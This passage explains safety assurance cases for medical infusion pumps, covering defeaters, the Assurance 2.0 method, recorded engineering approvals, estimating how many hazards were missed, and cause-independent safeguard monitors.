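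Safety cases can be one-sided because the people who write them want approval. Some methods therefore require authors to record *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. The term comes from philosophy, where a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. For the claim "the pump will not overdose the patient", a past overdose by a pump with the same verified property would be a rebutting defeater. The possibility of a wrong syringe would be an undercutting defeater, because the proof would hold even if the patient received five times the intended dose.

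Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, records each doubt, or defeater, in the case beside the claim it threatens, with its own argument. The developers can answer the doubt with evidence, change the design, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. An answer can also have defeaters. For example, having nurses scan the barcode answers the doubt about concentration, but the scanner might be broken, so the case must state what the pump does then. The aim is a case strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision.

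*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes a framework in which engineers approve a particular version of a formalisation for a declared scope. Their approval is a recorded decision and doesn't prove that the formalisation is right. For the pump, the record would name the person who accepted "no more than D units in any hour" as the meaning of "no overdose" and list the doubts that person knew about.

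### Hazards the assessor has not thought of

Defeaters record only doubts that somebody has had. An assessor usually knows less about the system than its developers do, so it is fair to object that the assessor cannot notice a hazard the developers missed. The 737 MAX supports this objection, because key FAA certification engineers did not know that MCAS had changed.

An assessor can rely partly on hazards that others have already identified. The University of Pennsylvania describes a project with FDA researchers to list the hazards, causes and control measures common to all infusion pumps. The related safety requirements came from hazards found in pumps already on the market. An assessor who had never seen this manufacturer's pump could check its properties against such a list. The list will not help with hazards introduced by a new feature, and the requirements are meant only as a minimum.

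The assessor can also find many of the gaps without seeing the design. Most of the overdoses in the table above can be found by asking what the sentence "no more than D units in any hour" allows. Developers may be worse at this because they know what they meant. A nurse who has loaded the wrong syringe, or a pilot who has landed on one wheel, has experienced a hazard that the developers may not know about.

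An assessor can roughly estimate how many hazards have been missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 25 in total, since 15 is 60 percent of 25. The teams found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss hazards that are hard to imagine. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to withhold approval, but a small one is only weak evidence that few hazards are missing.

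The remaining protection is a safeguard that works whatever the cause, like the RSS distance monitor. Tan reports that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such a safeguard, or an independent backup, for any weakly assured component. A monitor that stops the pump when the patient's breathing slows would respond to a wrong syringe, a wrong D or a cause nobody listed, as long as it can stop the drug in time. It would not help with an underdose, so a patient in pain would have to be awake and able to call a nurse.
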